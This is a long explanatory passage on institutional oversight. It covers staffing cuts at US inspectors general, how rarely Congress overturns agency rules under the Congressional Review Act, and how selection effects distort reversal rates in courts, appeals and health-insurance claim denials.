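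The offices often defend their budgets by pointing to the money they bring in. DoW OIG says it returned $9.88 to the government for every dollar spent between October 2025 and March 2026, and the health department's office reports $12.70 in expected recoveries per dollar. A few very large fraud cases can raise these averages. The averages also don't show how much an additional investigator would recover, which Congress needs to know when deciding whether to expand an office. And they leave out the value of investigating a reprisal or an abuse of authority that cost the government nothing.

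### The dismissals and the funding hold

Capacity also depends on the people whom inspectors general oversee. Early in his second term, President Trump dismissed 18 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and the reasons that the law requires. They included 11 of the 13 inspectors general in Cabinet departments, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026). Several sued, and a court agreed that the dismissals were improper but did not order their reinstatement, because the president could dismiss them again after giving notice. At one point, more than 55% of the inspector general posts that the president fills were vacant, according to *By leaving over 55% of presidentially appointed IG posts vacant*, an analysis by the advocacy group CREW.

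The offices kept working under acting leaders or new appointees, but by May 2026 the average Cabinet department's office had 19% fewer staff than in December 2024. The Partnership for Public Service found that the offices produced 15% fewer audit reports and 25% fewer investigative reports between October 2025 and March 2026, compared with their average for 2020 to 2024.

Part of that fall may have come from the government shutdown, which lasted 43 days, nearly a quarter of the six months. But the shutdown can't easily explain why the offices that lost the most staff also had the largest falls in investigative reports. The Treasury's office lost 31% of its staff and issued 55% fewer of these reports. The figures were 28% and 54% at the Education Department, and 25% and 59% at the Department of Housing and Urban Development. According to the Partnership, the law requires many audits but leaves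 most investigations to the inspector general's discretion, so an office short of staff cuts investigations first.

Congress has limited power to prevent this. It has rejected many of the administration's proposed budget cuts, but the administration can still shrink an office by paying staff to leave or by not filling vacancies (Partnership for Public Service, *Weakening the watchdogs*). The administration has proposed further cuts to inspectors general's budgets for fiscal 2027, according to Government Executive (2026).

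The leaders of an inspector general's office decide which complaints to pursue, so the choice depends on who they are as well as on how many people the office employs. Eleven current and former staff members told reporters for NOTUS's *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’* that some of the new inspectors general had promoted the president and his appointees, despite their legal duty to be independent. Some of these staff members may have opposed the new leadership from the start. If they are right, an office could keep up its number of investigations while avoiding the ones that would embarrass the administration.

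The administration also interrupted the flow of complaints. In September 2025 the White House budget office decided not to release funds to the Council, although it already had money in its account. The Council shut down for more than a month. The websites it hosts for a number of inspectors general went offline, along with the online forms for reporting fraud and waste.

A missing complaint form makes the ratio of investigations to complaints look better, because people who can't complain aren't counted. The ratio can also rise when an office opens fewer investigations, if complaints fall faster. At the Justice Department, allegations fell by 18% between the two six-month periods and new investigations fell by 8%, so the ratio rose from 1.0% to 1.2%.

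## How often does Congress overturn an agency's rule?

Since 1996 Congress has cancelled about one in every 2,200 rules that federal agencies have sent it. The Congressional Review Act, passed that year, lets Congress void a rule, whereas inspectors general can only recommend changes to an agency. Cancellations are rare mainly because the president normally has to agree, and the president usually appointed the people who wrote the rule.

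### How the Act works

Before a new rule takes effect, the agency must send it to both chambers of Congress and to GAO. If the rule is "major", usually because its economic effects reach $100 million a year, GAO has 15 days to report on it, and the rule normally can't take effect for 60 days. GAO (2026) found that 119 of the 462 major rules issued during the Biden administration, about a quarter, had effective dates inconsistent with the 60-day waiting period.

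Any member of Congress can then introduce a resolution of disapproval. The statute fixes its wording, so members can't amend it to keep the parts of a rule they support. Members have 60 days to introduce it, not counting long breaks, so the window often lasts several months.

The Act's main advantage is speed in the Senate. If a committee holds a resolution for 20 days, 30 senators can force it out of committee. Debate is limited to ten hours, and a resolution can pass with a simple majority, while most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster. The Senate must act within 60 Senate session days to use this fast track. Senator Mike Lee of Utah missed that deadline in 2026 with a resolution against the management plan for the Grand Staircase-Escalante National Monument. According to the Sierra Club (2026), which opposed the resolution, June 11 was the 60th day, and the resolution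 would now need 60 votes.

If both chambers pass a resolution, the president can sign or veto it, and Congress needs two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. A signed resolution voids the rule and stops the agency from issuing another in "substantially the same form" unless Congress later passes a law authorising one. Hart-Curran (2026) notes in *The Congressional Review Act in 2025* that the Act also bars courts from reviewing actions taken under it.

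When Congress adjourns before the 60 days are up, the count restarts in the next session. This "lookback" lets a new Congress cancel rules from the last months of the previous administration. In early 2025, for example, Congress could act on rules submitted since August 16, 2024.

### Why the president has to agree

Congress once had an easier method, the legislative veto. Many older statutes gave an agency power but let one or both chambers cancel the agency's actions without involving the president. The Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto in *INS v. Chadha* (1983).

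Jagdish Chadha came to the United States from Kenya and overstayed a student visa. An immigration judge suspended his deportation in 1974 because of hardship, but the statute let either chamber of Congress reverse such a decision. A House committee reviewed 340 of these cases and objected to six, including Chadha's. The House then reversed all six without a debate or a recorded vote.

The Court held that the House had in effect made law, which the Constitution requires both chambers to pass and then present to the president. Justice Byron White dissented, warning that the ruling would undo nearly 200 statutory provisions. He argued that Congress would have to either write impossibly detailed laws or give up control over the powers it delegated.

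The Congressional Review Act meets the Court's requirements, but the president's role makes it a much weaker check than the one White defended. Congress also continued to enact legislative vetoes after *Chadha*, with more than 400 by 2005, according to Louis Fisher, a specialist at the Congressional Research Service. Most required an agency to get a committee's approval for actions such as moving money between programmes. Agencies often comply because the same committees set their budgets.

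### The count

By December 2025, 42 resolutions of disapproval had become law, 22 of them that year. The newest entry in GAO's *FAQs on the Congressional Review Act*, from April 27, 2026, brings the total to 43. On December 3, 2026, the Senate voted 51–46 to cancel a federal decision that lets California regulate pollution from ships in port, according to Incumbent's *H.J. Res. 210* (2026). If President Trump signs the resolution, it will be the 44th.

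GAO's database held 92,249 rules in January 2026, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *GAO database on rules and major rules*. Congress had overturned 42 rules by then, equal to 0.046% of that total. The database is incomplete because agencies don't submit every rule. The Institute, which campaigns for less regulation, counts 107,650 rules in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, over nearly the same period. Using that count lowers the share to 0.039%, or about 1 in 2,600.

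Trump signed 38 of the 42 disapprovals enacted before April 2026, or 90%. Ballotpedia's *Trump signs more Congressional Review Act resolutions in 2025* (2025) puts his share at 95%, which does not match those counts. The April 2026 signing barely changes the share.

| President | Disapprovals signed | Disapprovals vetoed |
|---|---|---|
| George W. Bush | 1 | 0 |
| Barack Obama | 0 | 5 |
| Donald Trump, first term | 16 | 1 |
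| Joe Biden | 3 | 11 |
| Donald Trump, second term, to April 2026 | 23 | 0 |

### Why it takes a change of party

Almost every disapproval in the table overturned an action by the other party's administration. Presidents are very unlikely to sign a resolution overturning their own administration's rule, and a Congress led by the president's party seldom sends them one. The American Action Forum, a centre-right policy institute, concludes that the Act normally works only when the White House changes party and the new president's party controls both chambers. The closest case to an exception came in 2017, when Trump signed a resolution overturning a rule that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had issued that year, while an Obama appointee still ran it.

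Members of Congress introduced 208 resolutions to overturn agency rules in 2023 and 2024, when the presidency did not change party, according to the Regulatory Studies Center at George Washington University. That was far more than in any earlier Congress, but many were duplicates, and together they targeted 122 regulations. GAO's database lists 4,139 rules for the same two years.

| Stage, 2023–2024 | Number | Share of rules |
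|---|---|---|
| Rules in GAO's database | 4,139 | 100% |
| Rules a member tried to cancel | 122 | 2.9% |
| Rules both chambers voted to cancel | 11 | 0.3% |
| Rules cancelled | 0 | 0% |

Biden vetoed all 11. The Center suggests that some of the votes were partly for show. Democrats held a narrow Senate majority, and a few moderates facing hard elections could vote against a Biden rule to distance themselves from the administration, knowing that the veto would save it. If so, Congress seriously wanted to cancel fewer than 11 rules.

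Congress is much more likely to cancel a recent rule after a change of party. In early 2025 it cancelled 13 rules from the lookback period. If agencies had submitted 2024's rules at an even pace, about 750 would have fallen in that period, and Congress would have cancelled around 1.7% of them, nearly 40 times the long-run rate. This estimate is rough because agencies tend to hurry rules out at the end of a presidency.

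Most of the 13 rules were fairly minor. One restricted motor vehicles in a single national recreation area. The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* explains that the Biden administration had finished its most important rules before the lookback period began. More than 100 major rules without a court-ordered deadline still came out during the period, and Congress cancelled two of them. The article credits the White House office that managed the timing. Richard Revesz, one of the article's authors, ran that office, but the small number of cancelled major rules supports the point.

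Rules with court-ordered deadlines did worse. Agencies issued five of the 13 because advocacy groups had sued to make them finish the rules, and the courts' deadlines fell late in Biden's term. Congress overturned these five within months, and the agencies now face limits on issuing similar rules.

### Land plans and emission waivers

The other nine disapprovals of 2025 cancelled decisions that the Biden administration had never sent to Congress because it didn't consider them rules. Three of these decisions were Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) waivers that let California set its own vehicle emission standards, which federal law generally stops states from doing. Trump's EPA sent them to Congress as rules. GAO had said in 2023 that one of them wasn't a rule, and in March 2025 it said the same of all three. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises the chamber on its procedures, agreed.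 In May the Senate's Republican majority voted to treat them as rules anyway, and Trump signed the disapprovals in June.

The remaining six were Bureau of Land Management plans that set what people may do on large areas of public land, including where companies may drill or mine. GAO said these plans did count as rules, and the Senate's 60-day clock started with GAO's opinion. One plan dated from 2022. According to Ballotpedia, 31 legal scholars objected that GAO's view contradicted the long-standing understanding of land plans.

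In 2026 Congress acted without waiting for GAO. It cancelled a 2023 order that barred new mineral leasing for 20 years on about 225,504 acres near the Boundary Waters, a wilderness area in Minnesota. The Senate vote was 50–49, according to E&E News' *Congress overturns Biden’s Boundary Waters mining ban*.

Supporters of the wider use argue that agencies shouldn't be able to avoid review by deciding that an action isn't a rule. In *How Republicans supercharged a Clinton rule-busting law*, Brugger (2026) quotes Joe Luppino-Esposito of the Pacific Legal Foundation, a conservative legal group, who sees the change as a way to make agencies answer to elected lawmakers. In the Congressional Record's *H.J. Res. 88* (2025), Senator Shelley Moore Capito, who sponsored one of the waiver resolutions, called the waiver a "job-killing electric vehicle mandate." EPA similarly argues, about the newer waiver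 for ships in port, that California's standards raise the cost of goods across the country.

Critics reply that the Act covers rules, not every decision with wide effects, and that the new approach removes its time limit. If the limit starts to run only when someone submits an old decision or GAO gives an opinion on it, Congress can overturn decisions dating back to 1996. The Regulatory Review warns that this casts doubt on every land plan that an agency never submitted, and even on existing oil and gas leases. Brugger quotes James Goodwin of the Center for Progressive Reform, who says that creative use of the Act could "basically nullify the filibuster".

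The supporters are right that the agency under review shouldn't have the last word on whether review applies. But an independent referee would solve that problem, and Congress already had one in GAO. Republicans relied on GAO's opinion for the land plans and overrode it for the waivers. Capito told Brugger that similar cases would be "very, very rare". The Senate voted on the waiver for ships in port about 18 months after the first three votes.

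Courts may not settle the argument, because the Act limits their power to review what Congress does under it. California has sued, but Brugger thinks the courts are unlikely to restore the waivers. Courts have paid more attention to the ban on "substantially the same" rules, which a federal appeals court recently read narrowly. Under a broad reading, a single disapproval could bar an agency from regulating a whole subject.

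Brugger reports that Democrats, the minority party, have copied the tactic by forcing votes on Trump's rules but had not passed a resolution by February 2026. GovInfo's *Congressional Review Act*, an index of congressional business for 2026, lists resolutions against 27 separate decisions by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to withdraw earlier rules or guidance.

### Can Congress keep up with the rules?

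Congress has fewer people to study agencies than it had around 1980. According to the Brookings Institution's *Vital Statistics on Congress*, the Government Accountability Office shrank from about 5,000 employees around 1980 to about 3,000 in 2015, though it has since regained some staff. The Congressional Research Service, which answers members' questions on policy and law, went from roughly 850 employees to 600. House committees went from about 2,000 staff to about 1,200. The sharpest cut came in 1995, when a new Republican majority also closed the Office of Technology Assessment.

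The number of new rules has fallen too. GAO received 46,136 rules in the eleven and a half years to October 2007, or about 4,000 a year, and its database has grown by about 2,500 a year since then. Staffing per new rule may therefore be no worse than it was. But the stock of old rules has grown. The Code of Federal Regulations, which collects the rules in force, went from about 71,000 pages in 1975 to more than 180,000 by 2021.

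Floor time limits Congress's review of rules, as staffing does. If the Senate used its full ten hours of debate on each of the 1,971 rules that GAO's database lists for 2024, it would need almost 20,000 hours, more than twice the 8,760 hours in a year. Congress therefore could never review every rule individually on the floor, however many people it hired, and needs some way to find the few that deserve a vote.

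### Police patrols and fire alarms

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two ways Congress can find out when an agency has violated its intent. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of the agency's work on its own initiative. In "fire alarm" oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups the means to spot violations and complain to the agency, a court or Congress. Inspector-general hotlines, rights to sue an agency and rights to comment on a draft rule are all fire alarms in this sense.

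McCubbins and Schwartz argued that members of Congress sensibly prefer alarms to patrols. On patrol, members spend much of their time reviewing decisions that trouble nobody and still miss most violations. With alarms, the people affected do most of the searching, and members get the credit for helping them. Scholars who saw few patrols had concluded that Congress was neglecting oversight, but it might have been relying on alarms instead.

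A made-up example shows how much difference alarms can make. Suppose agencies issue 2,000 rules a year, 40 of them contrary to what Congress intended, and committee staff can study 100. If they pick at random, they can expect to find two of the bad rules. If people complain about 30 of the bad rules and 70 harmless ones, the staff can study those 100 instead and find all 30. They will miss the other ten bad rules, though a random patrol would have had a 5% chance of catching each.

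The Congressional Review Act's Senate sponsors described it similarly in a 1996 statement, saying that it lets the public draw elected officials' attention to worrying rules. Cramer (2026), a defence of the Act by the Republican senator Kevin Cramer, quotes the statement.

One objection is that alarms work best for people who are organised. A trade association will notice a costly paragraph in a long regulation, while a million people who each lose $20 probably won't. Alarms can also be false. Arthur Lupia and McCubbins found in a 1994 paper that legislators can learn from an alarm only under certain conditions, such as when the person raising it shares their interests or would be penalised for lying.

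The theory is also hard to test, because when Congress doesn't intervene, it could mean that agencies are doing what it wants or that nobody is monitoring them. Terry Moe criticised this research in 1987 for inferring congressional control too readily and paying too little attention to presidents and to agencies' independence.

Later research found more patrolling than the theory might suggest. Joel Aberbach's *Keeping a Watchful Eye* (1990) showed that oversight took up about 8% of committees' hearing and meeting days in 1961 and about 25% in 1983. Brian Feinstein's *Congress in the Administrative State* (2018) found that problems at agencies were roughly a fifth less likely to recur if they led to an oversight hearing than similar problems that didn't. Committees may have chosen problems that agencies could easily fix, which could explain part of the difference. Still, the result suggests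 that Congress can change what agencies do without cancelling anything.

Another weakness of fire-alarm oversight is that it can detect problems well and still achieve little if the person in charge of the agency can block the remedy. In 2023 and 2024, members of Congress easily found rules that somebody objected to, and both chambers voted 11 times under the Congressional Review Act to overturn one. The president vetoed every resolution, so the rules survived.

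### The United Kingdom

The UK Parliament rejects government rules even more rarely than Congress does. Ministers make most of these rules as statutory instruments, using powers from an Act of Parliament. Some instruments need approval from both Houses. Many others become law unless one House objects within 40 days. Members can normally only accept or reject the whole text.

According to research by the Hansard Society, a charity that studies Parliament, lawmakers rejected fewer than 20 of roughly 170,000 instruments between 1950 and the mid-2010s, or about 0.01%. Many of those instruments needed no parliamentary procedure, so Parliament rejected a somewhat larger share of those it could stop. The House of Commons last rejected one in 1979.

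Party loyalty is again much of the reason. The government usually has a majority in the Commons, so its own supporters would have to vote down a minister's rule. It has no such majority in the House of Lords, but by convention the Lords hardly ever use their power to reject rules. In October 2015 they voted to delay a cut to tax credits, which top up the incomes of low-paid workers, and the government dropped the cut a month later. That defeat doesn't count as a rejection because the Lords only postponed their approval.

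## Which decisions reach review, and what does a reversal rate show?

Courts, inspectors general and legislatures mostly examine decisions that somebody has challenged. People challenge some decisions much more readily than others, so the ones that reach a reviewer can differ greatly from the rest. This selection effect complicates the reversal rate, which is the share of reviewed decisions that the reviewer overturns. A high rate can come from a careless agency, or from a careful one whose few mistakes are easy to spot.

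### Why close cases go to trial

Few ordinary lawsuits reach trial. *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984), one of the most cited articles in American law, offers a model of which disputes people settle and which they take to court. In the model, each side estimates the plaintiff's chance of winning, and the two sides settle unless their estimates are far apart.

Suppose a cyclist sues a driver for $100,000 after an accident, and a trial would cost each of them $15,000 more than a settlement. If the cyclist sees a 50% chance of winning, a trial is worth $50,000 minus the extra $15,000, so the cyclist will settle for $35,000 or more. If the driver puts the cyclist's chance at 16%, the driver expects a trial to cost $16,000 plus the extra $15,000, and will pay at most $31,000. No settlement suits both of them, so they go to trial. More generally, a case goes to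 trial when

P_p − P_d > (C − S) / J

P_p and P_d are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning. C and S are the two sides' combined costs of a trial and of a settlement, and J is the amount at stake. In the example, the left side is 0.34 and the right side is 0.30.

The estimates differ because neither side knows exactly how a court will see the facts. Priest and Klein imagined accidents arranged along a line from the most careful driver to the most careless. The legal standard is a point on that line, and drivers on the careless side of it lose. Both parties know where the standard is, but they make random errors in judging where their accident falls.

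Klerman and Lee (2025), in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, show why these errors matter most in close cases. If the plaintiff places the accident at the standard, and the defendant places it one standard deviation (a typical-sized error) to the careful side, they estimate the plaintiff's chances at 50% and 16%. If the driver was plainly careful, the plaintiff might place the accident two standard deviations to the careful side and the defendant three, which makes their estimates 2.2% and 0.1%. The parties disagree about the facts as much as before, but their estimates differ by only about two percentage points, too little to justify a trial.

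Trials therefore consist largely of close cases. As the parties get better at predicting outcomes, only cases very near the legal standard go to trial, and about half fall on each side of it. Priest and Klein concluded that plaintiffs would tend to win about 50% of trials, whichever side the standard favoured. The prediction applies only if both sides have the same amount at stake. For example, doctors who might lose their reputation as well as money would settle more of the cases they seem likely to lose, so patients would win fewer than half of the cases that go to trial.

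### How well the theory has held up

The 50% prediction made the article famous, but Klerman and Lee think its lasting contribution is the simpler point that litigated cases are not a random sample of disputes. They regard David Studdert and Michelle Mello's study of medical malpractice as perhaps the best test. Experts read the files of settled and litigated claims and judged whether a medical error had occurred. Claims they judged to involve an error went to trial 10% of the time, compared with 23% for the other claims.

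Trials can also overrepresent strong claims. Klerman studied private criminal prosecutions in the thirteenth century, when judges for a time took jury verdicts even in cases that the parties had already settled. Juries found 82% of defendants guilty in the litigated cases and 37% in the settled ones. Because trials in the malpractice study overrepresented weak claims instead, no standard correction will turn a win rate into a measure of how many claims were good.

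The evidence for the 50% prediction is weak. Nearly all studies of plaintiffs' win rates found some other figure, although most weren't fair tests because the two sides often had different amounts at stake. Priest and Klein also overestimated how often people settle. They inferred a 99% settlement rate from a 1% trial rate, but judges end many cases without a trial, and a better estimate for the United States is about two-thirds. The parties are therefore probably worse at predicting outcomes than the theory requires. However, Joel Waldfogel found win rates close to 50% where trials were rare and far from 50% where they were common, which fits the theory.

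Klerman and Lee reject Priest and Klein's stronger claim that selection makes it impossible to infer anything about the law or the quality of claims from win rates. They cite research on job discrimination suits, which people are more likely to bring in a recession because new work is hard to find. Plaintiffs win a smaller share of trials in recessions, which is expected if more of the claims are weak. A change in a win rate can therefore be informative even when its level isn't.

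### What changes on appeal

A case goes to trial only if the two sides fail to settle, but the loser can start an appeal alone. The winner can still offer a settlement, but has less reason to pay much for one after winning. Many people appeal even though they are unlikely to succeed. Shavell puts the number of US appeals in the hundreds of thousands a year and reports that about three-quarters fail.

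Costs explain some of this. Appellants don't pay for the judges' time or, usually, for the other side's lawyers, so an appeal with a poor chance can still be worth bringing. Someone with a good argument but a small claim may find their own costs too high. People also differ in how willing they are to litigate. *The Litigious Plaintiff Hypothesis* (1997) assumed that individuals vary more in this than companies do, so the most determined individuals would be overrepresented in court. In over 200,000 federal civil cases, suits by individuals did go to trial more often than other suits, and those plaintiffs won less often.

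Reversal rates also differ between plaintiffs and defendants. Theodore Eisenberg and Michael Heise followed 8,038 civil trials in 46 large US counties, which led to 549 completed appeals. Appeals courts reversed in 41.5% of the appeals that defendants brought and 21.5% of those that plaintiffs brought. These rates are consistent with three explanations. Trial courts may have made more mistakes in plaintiffs' favour. Defendants may choose their appeals more carefully, since many are companies or insurers with long experience of litigation. Appeals judges may distrust juries that award damages.

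### Avoiding a bad precedent

Experience matters partly because an appeal can create a precedent, a ruling that courts must follow in later cases. In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), the legal scholar Marc Galanter distinguished "one-shotters", who rarely go to court, from "repeat players", such as insurers and government agencies, who go often. Unlike a one-shotter, a repeat player cares about the rule that will govern its future cases as well as about winning the current one, so it has reason to settle cases likely to produce an unfavorable rule and fight those likely to produce a favorable one.

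Suppose an agency has denied a $5,000 benefit to 10,000 people because of a doubtful reading of a statute. One of them sues and wins in a trial court. That ruling doesn't bind other judges, so the agency can pay the $5,000 and go on denying the benefit to everyone else. If 50 more people sue and win, the agency will have paid $255,000. If it appeals and loses, the appeals court's ruling will bind every trial court in the region. If 4,000 of the people denied the benefit live there, losing could cost the agency $20 million. Even with a 70% chance of winning, the expected cost of appealing is $6 million, far more than the agency could save by winning.

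The agency can also protect its position when it wins at trial. If the claimant appeals, the agency can offer to pay the full $5,000, and accepting the offer normally ends the case before the appeals court rules. Most claimants would accept, but an advocacy group that wants a ruling for all 10,000 people might find a client who would refuse.

The Supreme Court made this strategy safer for the US government in *United States v. Mendoza* (1984). A trial court had ruled in favour of a group of Filipino war veterans who wanted American citizenship, and the government dropped its appeal. Another veteran later argued that the government was bound by the earlier ruling. The justices unanimously disagreed, partly because the government would otherwise have to appeal every case it lost. They also wanted several courts to consider a difficult question before the Supreme Court settled it. These are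 reasonable concerns, but the decision also lets an agency lose repeatedly in trial courts without changing its policy. The Australian government similarly did not appeal a series of tribunal rulings against Robodebt, its automated debt scheme.

An agency that avoids risky appeals will have a better record in the appeals courts than its policies deserve, because the judges will mostly see cases that it expected to win.

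### When the reviewer chooses

When reviewers can refuse cases, their choices also affect the reversal rate. In the twentieth century, the federal courts of appeals reversed in about 30% of their published decisions, while the Supreme Court reversed in around 60% of the cases it heard. In *Case Selection and the Study of Judicial Politics*, Kastellec and Lax (2008) think the main reason for the difference is that the justices pick cases they want to reverse, while appeals courts hear many routine ones.

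Kastellec and Lax then tested how badly a court's choice of cases could mislead someone trying to learn its views. They took real appeals court cases from 1960 to 1990 about whether a police search was lawful, and made ten copies of the set to get 12,610 cases. They then simulated a Supreme Court whose views they knew exactly. Each fact about a search, such as whether the police had a warrant or entered a home, raised or lowered the Court's probability of upholding the search by a fixed amount, and a random draw based on that probability decided each case. The police won about 75% of the cases.

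In each run of the simulation, the Court heard 300 cases. It took about 180 of them at random and the other 120 or so by a rule, such as choosing close cases or cases with surprising outcomes. Kastellec and Lax estimated the Court's views from those 300 cases alone, as a scholar of the real Court would, and used the estimates to predict the outcomes of the cases it hadn't heard. They ran the simulation 1,000 times for each rule.

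| How the simulated Court chose cases | Unheard cases predicted wrongly (typical run) |
|---|---|
| All at random | 19% |
| Close cases | 18% |
| Surprising outcomes for either side | 30% |
| Surprising losses for the police | 53% |

Always guessing that the police would win, whatever the facts, would be wrong only 25% of the time. The individual estimates could be just as misleading. A home search was actually about 40 percentage points less likely to survive than a search elsewhere, but when the Court chose surprising cases for both sides, the typical estimate showed it as slightly more likely to survive.

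A preference for close cases barely reduced the accuracy of these predictions. The larger errors came when the simulated Court's choice of cases depended on whether the outcome was unusual. Nobody knows how often the real justices choose cases that way, so the simulation can show only how large the errors could be. It also favors the predictions by assuming that the Court takes 60% of its cases at random, which the real Court doesn't do.

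These errors can make obedient judges look disobedient. David Klein and Robert Hume used Supreme Court rulings to predict how the justices would decide appeals court cases about searches, and counted 21% of the appeals courts' decisions as noncompliant. In the simulation, the predictions were wrong about 19% of the time even with random selection and perfectly compliant lower courts. Kastellec and Lax also found that in 42% of the supposedly noncompliant decisions, the judges had apparently defied the Supreme Court to rule against their own political leanings, which more likely means that the measure was wrong.

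### What losers know about errors

Selection can also be useful, because a reviewer who waits for complaints benefits from whatever losers know about mistakes. Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, argues that this is why societies have appeals. Appeals concentrate expensive review on a small group of cases in which mistakes are more common, which can be cheaper than making every trial more accurate. The losers' knowledge also explains why they, rather than higher courts, normally decide which cases are appealed.

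The argument works best if the cost of appealing deters people whose cases the court decided correctly. Suppose a reversal is worth $10,000 to the loser, and the appeals court reverses 90% of wrong decisions and 5% of right ones. An appeal is worth $9,000 on average to someone with a wrong decision and $500 to someone with a right one. If an appeal costs $2,000, only people with wrong decisions will bring one. At $300, everyone will appeal unless the state adds a fee, and at $12,000, nobody will appeal unless the state pays part of the cost.

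Daughety and Reinganum (2000), in *Appealing judgments*, summarise Shavell's result as requiring that the appeals court be more accurate than the trial court, that the fee or subsidy be set correctly, and that judges not treat the appeal itself as evidence of a mistake. If judges knew that only wrong decisions were appealed, they could reverse all of them without reading the filings. Litigants who had lost correctly decided cases would then start appealing too, and an appeal would no longer be a sign of error. Shavell acknowledges that no legal doctrine seems to forbid this inference.

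In Daughety and Reinganum's model, judges treat a litigant's decision to appeal as a clue to the correct interpretation of the law. A court with fewer resources may rely more on this clue, which can make the clue less reliable and the court's decisions less well informed. An overloaded court may therefore learn less from what appellants know, even though it needs that information more.

A single fee also sorts appeals badly when people have different amounts at stake. A $2,000 fee won't deter someone with $100,000 at stake from appealing a correct decision, because even a 5% chance of overturning it is worth $5,000. But the same fee makes a wrong decision not worth appealing if only $1,000 is at stake. The system also depends on losers recognising mistakes, which is hard when they never see the reasons for a decision.

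Even when losing parties are fully informed, errors may never reach review. *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (Shavell, 2006) models officials who know the cost of an appeal and can predict who will bring one. Suppose the correct award is $10,000 and an appeal costs the claimant $2,000. An official who wants to pay as little as possible will award $8,000, because the claimant would then gain nothing by appealing. No one appeals, so the reversal rate is zero even though every award is $2,000 too low. With several levels of appeal, the shortfall can be as large as their combined costs. Real officials can't predict appeals this well, and Shavell shows that some appeals do occur once officials are uncertain about who will appeal.

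### When errors are harder to see

A hypothetical agency makes 10,000 decisions, of which 1,000 are wrong. The losing parties appeal 5% of the wrong decisions and 0.5% of the right ones, so the reviewer receives 50 appeals against wrong decisions and 45 against right ones. The reviewer reverses 90% of the wrong decisions it sees and mistakenly reverses 5% of the right ones. That makes about 47 reversals in 95 appeals, a reversal rate of about 50%, but the reviewer corrects only 45 of the agency's 1,000 errors, or 4.5%.

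Now suppose the agency makes just as many mistakes, but they look like correct decisions to the people affected. Those people appeal only 0.5% of them, the same rate as for correct decisions. The reviewer receives five appeals against wrong decisions, the reversal rate drops to 13.5%, and the share of errors corrected drops to 0.45%. The table compares this case with one in which the agency makes half as many mistakes, all as easy to notice as before.

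| | Original agency | Half as many errors | Same errors, harder to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Appeals | 95 | 72.5 | 50 |
| Reversals | 47.3 | 24.9 | 6.8 |
| Reversal rate | 50% | 34% | 13.5% |
| Errors corrected | 4.5% | 4.5% | 0.45% |
| Errors left standing | 955 | 477.5 | 995.5 |

The agency that hides its errors has a much lower reversal rate than the one that halves them. It also receives fewer appeals, which its managers could present as a sign of public satisfaction. If its errors are also subtle enough that the reviewer misses half of those appealed, the reversal rate falls further, to 9.5%, and the share of errors corrected falls to 0.25%.

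The share of errors that review corrects is a_w × q_w, where a_w is the share of wrong decisions that people appeal and q_w is the share of those appealed decisions that the reviewer reverses. The published reversal rate gives neither number, and finding a_w requires knowing how many unappealed decisions are wrong. The reversal rate doesn't determine the error rate either. With the same reviewer, a 50% reversal rate could come from an agency that is wrong 1% of the time, if people appeal 55% of its wrong decisions and 0.5% of its right ones. It could also come from one that is wrong 53% of the time, if people can't tell its right decisions from its wrong ones.

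### Who appeals a denied health insurance claim?

US health insurance offers some of the best evidence on who appeals, because federal rules require many insurers to report their denials. Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to government-run Medicare, often require prior authorization, meaning the insurer must approve a treatment before it will pay. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) counts 4.1 million full or partial denials that year. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these, and insurers partly or fully overturned 80.7% of the denials that were appealed.

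People who buy their own insurance on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace, appeal far less often. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) found that insurers denied about 85 million claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks. Patients appealed at least 262,982 of those denials, or about 0.3%, and won roughly a third of the time.

| Denials | Appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Denials overturned |
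|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage authorizations, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| Traditional Medicare authorizations, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% |
| HealthCare.gov in-network claims, 2024 | 0.3% | About a third | 0.1% |

The marketplace figures cover bills for care that patients have already received, so an appeal is often about money rather than whether someone can have an operation. Administrative problems, such as duplicate or incomplete claims, account for 25% of the reasons insurers gave for denials, and medical necessity for only 5%. But some people don't appeal because they don't know they can. Only 34% of marketplace enrollees in a 2023 survey knew they had a right to take a dispute to an independent reviewer. Of the denials that insurers upheld, patients took about 4% to independent review.

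In traditional Medicare, the government's own coverage, a high reversal rate has coincided with very little correction. In 2022, patients and suppliers appealed 1.5% of denied requests for certain medical equipment and won 63.9% of those appeals. They appealed 19.6% of denials for non-emergency ambulance transport and won 26.3%. Appeals therefore overturned about 1% of the equipment denials and 5% of the ambulance denials. Someone who looked only at success rates would wrongly conclude that appeals did more for people who needed equipment.

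Insurers' figures vary just as much. At Kaiser, patients appealed 1.6% of Medicare Advantage denials and won 51% of those appeals, while at Centene they won 95.5%. Potter (2026), in *Half of Denials Get Reversed*, reports a Bloomberg analysis of five large insurers, whose patients won about half of their appeals in 2025 and up to nine in ten in some plans. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that insurers denied at least one in eight standard prior authorization requests that year across Medicare Advantage, the marketplace and Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes.

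The 80.7% success rate of Medicare Advantage appeals probably overstates the share of all denials that are wrong, because doctors are likely to appeal the ones they think they can overturn. Some appeals also succeed because the doctor supplies a document missing from the original request, in which case the insurer may have been right to refuse on the information it had.

A random sample avoids the first of these problems. The health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) sampled 250 prior authorization denials that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. Experts reviewed the case files, and physicians examined the medical records in some of them. The office estimated that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That year, insurers overturned more than 80% of the denials that patients appealed.

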